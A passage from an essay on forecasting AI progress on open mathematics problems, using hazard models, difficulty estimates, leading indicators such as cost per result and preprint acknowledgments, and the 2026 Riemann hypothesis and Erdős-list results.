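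Difficulty is also hard to estimate before models start solving problems. If every model fails a problem, its difficulty could be just above the best model's ability or far beyond it. Ho and colleagues thought this probably made their difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks too high, which would make forecasts based on them too late. Estimates can be stable for tests containing problems that many models solve, such as AIME and MATH-500. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted item response models to 12 AI models' results on several such mathematics tests, then repeated each fit with one AI model left out. The estimated difficulties barely changed, with average correlations of at least 0.97.

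Using a single ability score for all tasks is a simplification, but a reasonable one. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on others. Adding more kinds of ability can make the estimated dates less stable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, and extrapolates to estimate when AI will overtake the best human experts in one of them, "Fluid Intelligence". Four of its ten runs settled on a slightly different solution, which moved the dates by a few months to years.

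### The chance of a solution each month

For a single famous problem there is no score to follow, since it is either open or solved. A hazard model estimates the chance that someone solves it in a given month. If people make *n* attempts that month, and each independently has a chance *q* of success, then

$$h=1-(1-q)^n$$

The chance that the problem is still open after several months is the product of 1 − *h* over those months. The value of *q* rises with the budget per attempt and the model's ability, so the item response formula can help estimate it.

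The number of attempts can matter as much as ability. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, one attempt a month gives it an 11% chance of success within a year and an average wait of more than eight years. With 100 attempts a month, the chance is 63% in the first month, at a cost of $30,000 if each attempt costs $300. A company that decides to work on topology could therefore get a result years earlier without improving its models.

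But *q* varies widely between problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report Astra's repeated attempts at the FrontierMath Erdős problems. Epoch completed at least two attempts on 61 of the problems, and 14 of the 192 attempts (7%) succeeded. If every problem had the same 7% chance per attempt, Astra would have solved about a dozen. It solved five, and two of those accounted for ten of the 14 successes. Using an average *q* for a whole subfield would therefore make its hard problems look much closer to being solved than they are.

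One can also estimate how fast a whole list of problems is being solved. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 conjectures between August and October 29, 2026, which is about 9% of the remaining problems each month. At a constant rate, they would have solved half the list by about March 2027. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, though, because many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release and easier problems tend to be solved first.

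The main practical difficulty is that outsiders rarely know *n*. In a September Mastodon thread, Tao (2026) wrote that no clear frontier separates problems AI can solve from those it can't. He blamed this partly on how quickly the technology was changing and partly on companies' refusal to disclose their failures. If a problem is still open, outsiders can't tell whether AI has failed on it a thousand times or never tried it. Tao also observed that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can prompt a massive AI effort to solve it. The number of attempts may therefore jump just when human experts are getting close.

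### Too few problems in each subfield

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures at the standard budget. The 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The upper end is the rate *p* at which a result as low as two would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{68}{k}p^k(1-p)^{68-k}=0.025$$

The lower end is the rate at which two or more solutions would have only a 2.5% chance.

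If scores on this list rose at the Tier 4 pace of 0.24 a month, a model with Astra's budget would solve half of it about 14 months later, around October 2027. Starting from 10% would move the date to about May 2027, and starting from 0.4% would move it to about July 2028. This range covers only the uncertainty in the starting point. The pace is also a guess, because Tier 4 is a different kind of test and nobody has published a second score on this list at the same budget.

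The uncertainty is greater for a single subfield. About ten of the 68 conjectures are geometric, concerning points, distances or convex shapes, and Astra solved none of them. That result is compatible with any success rate from 0 to about 31%. The conjectures also amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because three are versions of one question about the number of colors needed for the plane.

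Suppose AI is six months further behind in one subfield than in another. At the Tier 4 pace, it would score about 19% in the first when it scored 50% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a test would need just over 30 problems from each subfield. The problems' difficulty should also be close to the models' current ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose problems are all about equally hard measures well only over a narrow range of ability, while a test with a wide spread of difficulty has few problems at any one level and gives noisy results.

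Until such tests exist, a sensible starting point is to give every subfield the same forecast and adjust each one only as far as the data justify. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Ten failures in geometry would lower its estimate slightly, and 100 failures on problems of similar difficulty would lower it much more.

### Leading indicators for a subfield

Because there are so few scores, a forecaster has to look for earlier signs. The table lists five, with their values in 2026 and what each would have suggested at the time.

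| Indicator | Value in 2026 | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results on a famous problem | October: a quarter of the strip ruled out for zeros of the zeta function | The Riemann hypothesis is closer than experts thought |
| Cost per result | ProofCouncil's cost per solved First Proof problem fell from $457 in June to $210 in October | People can afford more attempts in every subfield |
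| Success on specialists' lemmas | Best system passed six or seven of ten in June and nine in October | AI can do much of the routine proving in many subjects |
| Formal coverage | Thin in topology and parts of geometry | Results there will come late |
| Use by researchers | AI acknowledged in 4% of mathematics preprints in April and 25% in August | AI is becoming useful well beyond famous problems |

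Success on lemmas is probably the best sign of publishable results, because lemmas are a large part of ordinary papers. But it would have been a poor predictor of landmark results, because AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and Howlett reports that in the June round that followed, the best system earned the equivalent of a C–.

The fall in cost lets a given budget buy more attempts, so it is more useful in a hazard model than as a sign of ability. It doesn't indicate which subfield will be reached.

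Formal coverage would have predicted progress correctly in topology but not in geometry, and it is becoming less informative as models get better at filling the gaps. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level formalization tasks. One was a 2006 algebra theorem whose published proof relied on three results missing from the formal library, and the model found a different proof.

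Researchers' use of AI may turn out to be the most informative sign, because authors already file their preprints by subject. Epoch AI found that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Repeating this count every month for each subject would give a much larger sample than any benchmark. The counts would still depend on researchers' habits as well as AI's ability, since topologists, for example, might be slower to try AI or to acknowledge it.

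### From the zero-free strip to the full proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of whether partial results are a useful indicator. OpenAI released its partial result on October 6, and the full proof came 45 days later.

Litt's January forecast of a 15% chance within ten years works out to about 0.14% a month, or about a 0.2% chance of a proof within 45 days of October 6. A forecaster who multiplied the monthly chance by ten because of the partial result would still have given only a 2% chance. The monthly chance would have had to be 37% for a proof within 45 days to be as likely as not.

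Not every partial result deserves such a large update. By autumn 2026, AI had made major partial progress on at least four other famous questions: whether a fluid with no outside force can develop a singularity, the Yang–Mills problem, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Only the fluid question had a full answer by early December. If the results on the last two date from OpenAI's October release, the five questions spent a combined total of about nine months partly solved. Two solutions in that time is a rate of about 20% a month for each question, with a 95% interval from 3% to over 50%. Even that interval overstates the evidence, because Alpöge released both solutions on the same day and had worked with Claude on each.

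The October theorem may not have helped. It came from a different company, and Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude at the hypothesis in August. The two results may have come close together mainly because both companies' models had become strong enough for this part of number theory at about the same time. If so, a partial result is also evidence about neighboring problems, and a forecaster should raise their estimates for the whole subfield.

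### What could change the pace

AI could speed up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to prepare its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When models from all developers were included, scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

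The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and proving a stated conjecture is a very clear example. It is less informative about choosing questions or building theories. Doubling the Tier 4 slope of 0.24 to account for METR's finding would also be wrong, because that slope was measured mostly after October 2025 and already includes the acceleration.

Only further acceleration would change the forecast. If the monthly gain starts at 0.24 and doubles over each year, a model that solves 3% of a list would reach 50% after about 10 months instead of 14. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty from starting with only two solved problems.

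A shortage of good problems could make progress look slower. In the September thread, Tao (2026) wrote that people were using up the supply of fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving most of them.

For example, suppose a subfield has 100 open problems. Half have a 20% chance of being solved each month, and the other half have a 2% chance. AI would solve about 11 in the first month and fewer than two in the twelfth, even though the models had not changed. A forecaster who looked only at the totals would think progress had stalled. The shortage might also reduce the supply of new problems. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions if AI users rush to solve them first.

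However, AI shows no sign of running out of hard problems. In *Math 2.0*, slides from an October lecture, Tao (2026) says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Since difficulty has no upper limit, a subfield can keep producing problems beyond any given model.

Computing power limits how many of these problems companies can attempt seriously. When OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes, for example, the other Millennium problems became less likely to be solved that month, regardless of their difficulty. Spending more on the same model also brings diminishing returns. On the Erdős list, about 11 times the original spending raised the number of solved problems only from two to five. The next elevenfold increase would cost another $2.4 million. It would bring the total to about 12 if it multiplied the number by 2.5 again, or to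 eight if it added three problems again. Two data points aren't enough to show which pattern holds, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how results grow with the budget.
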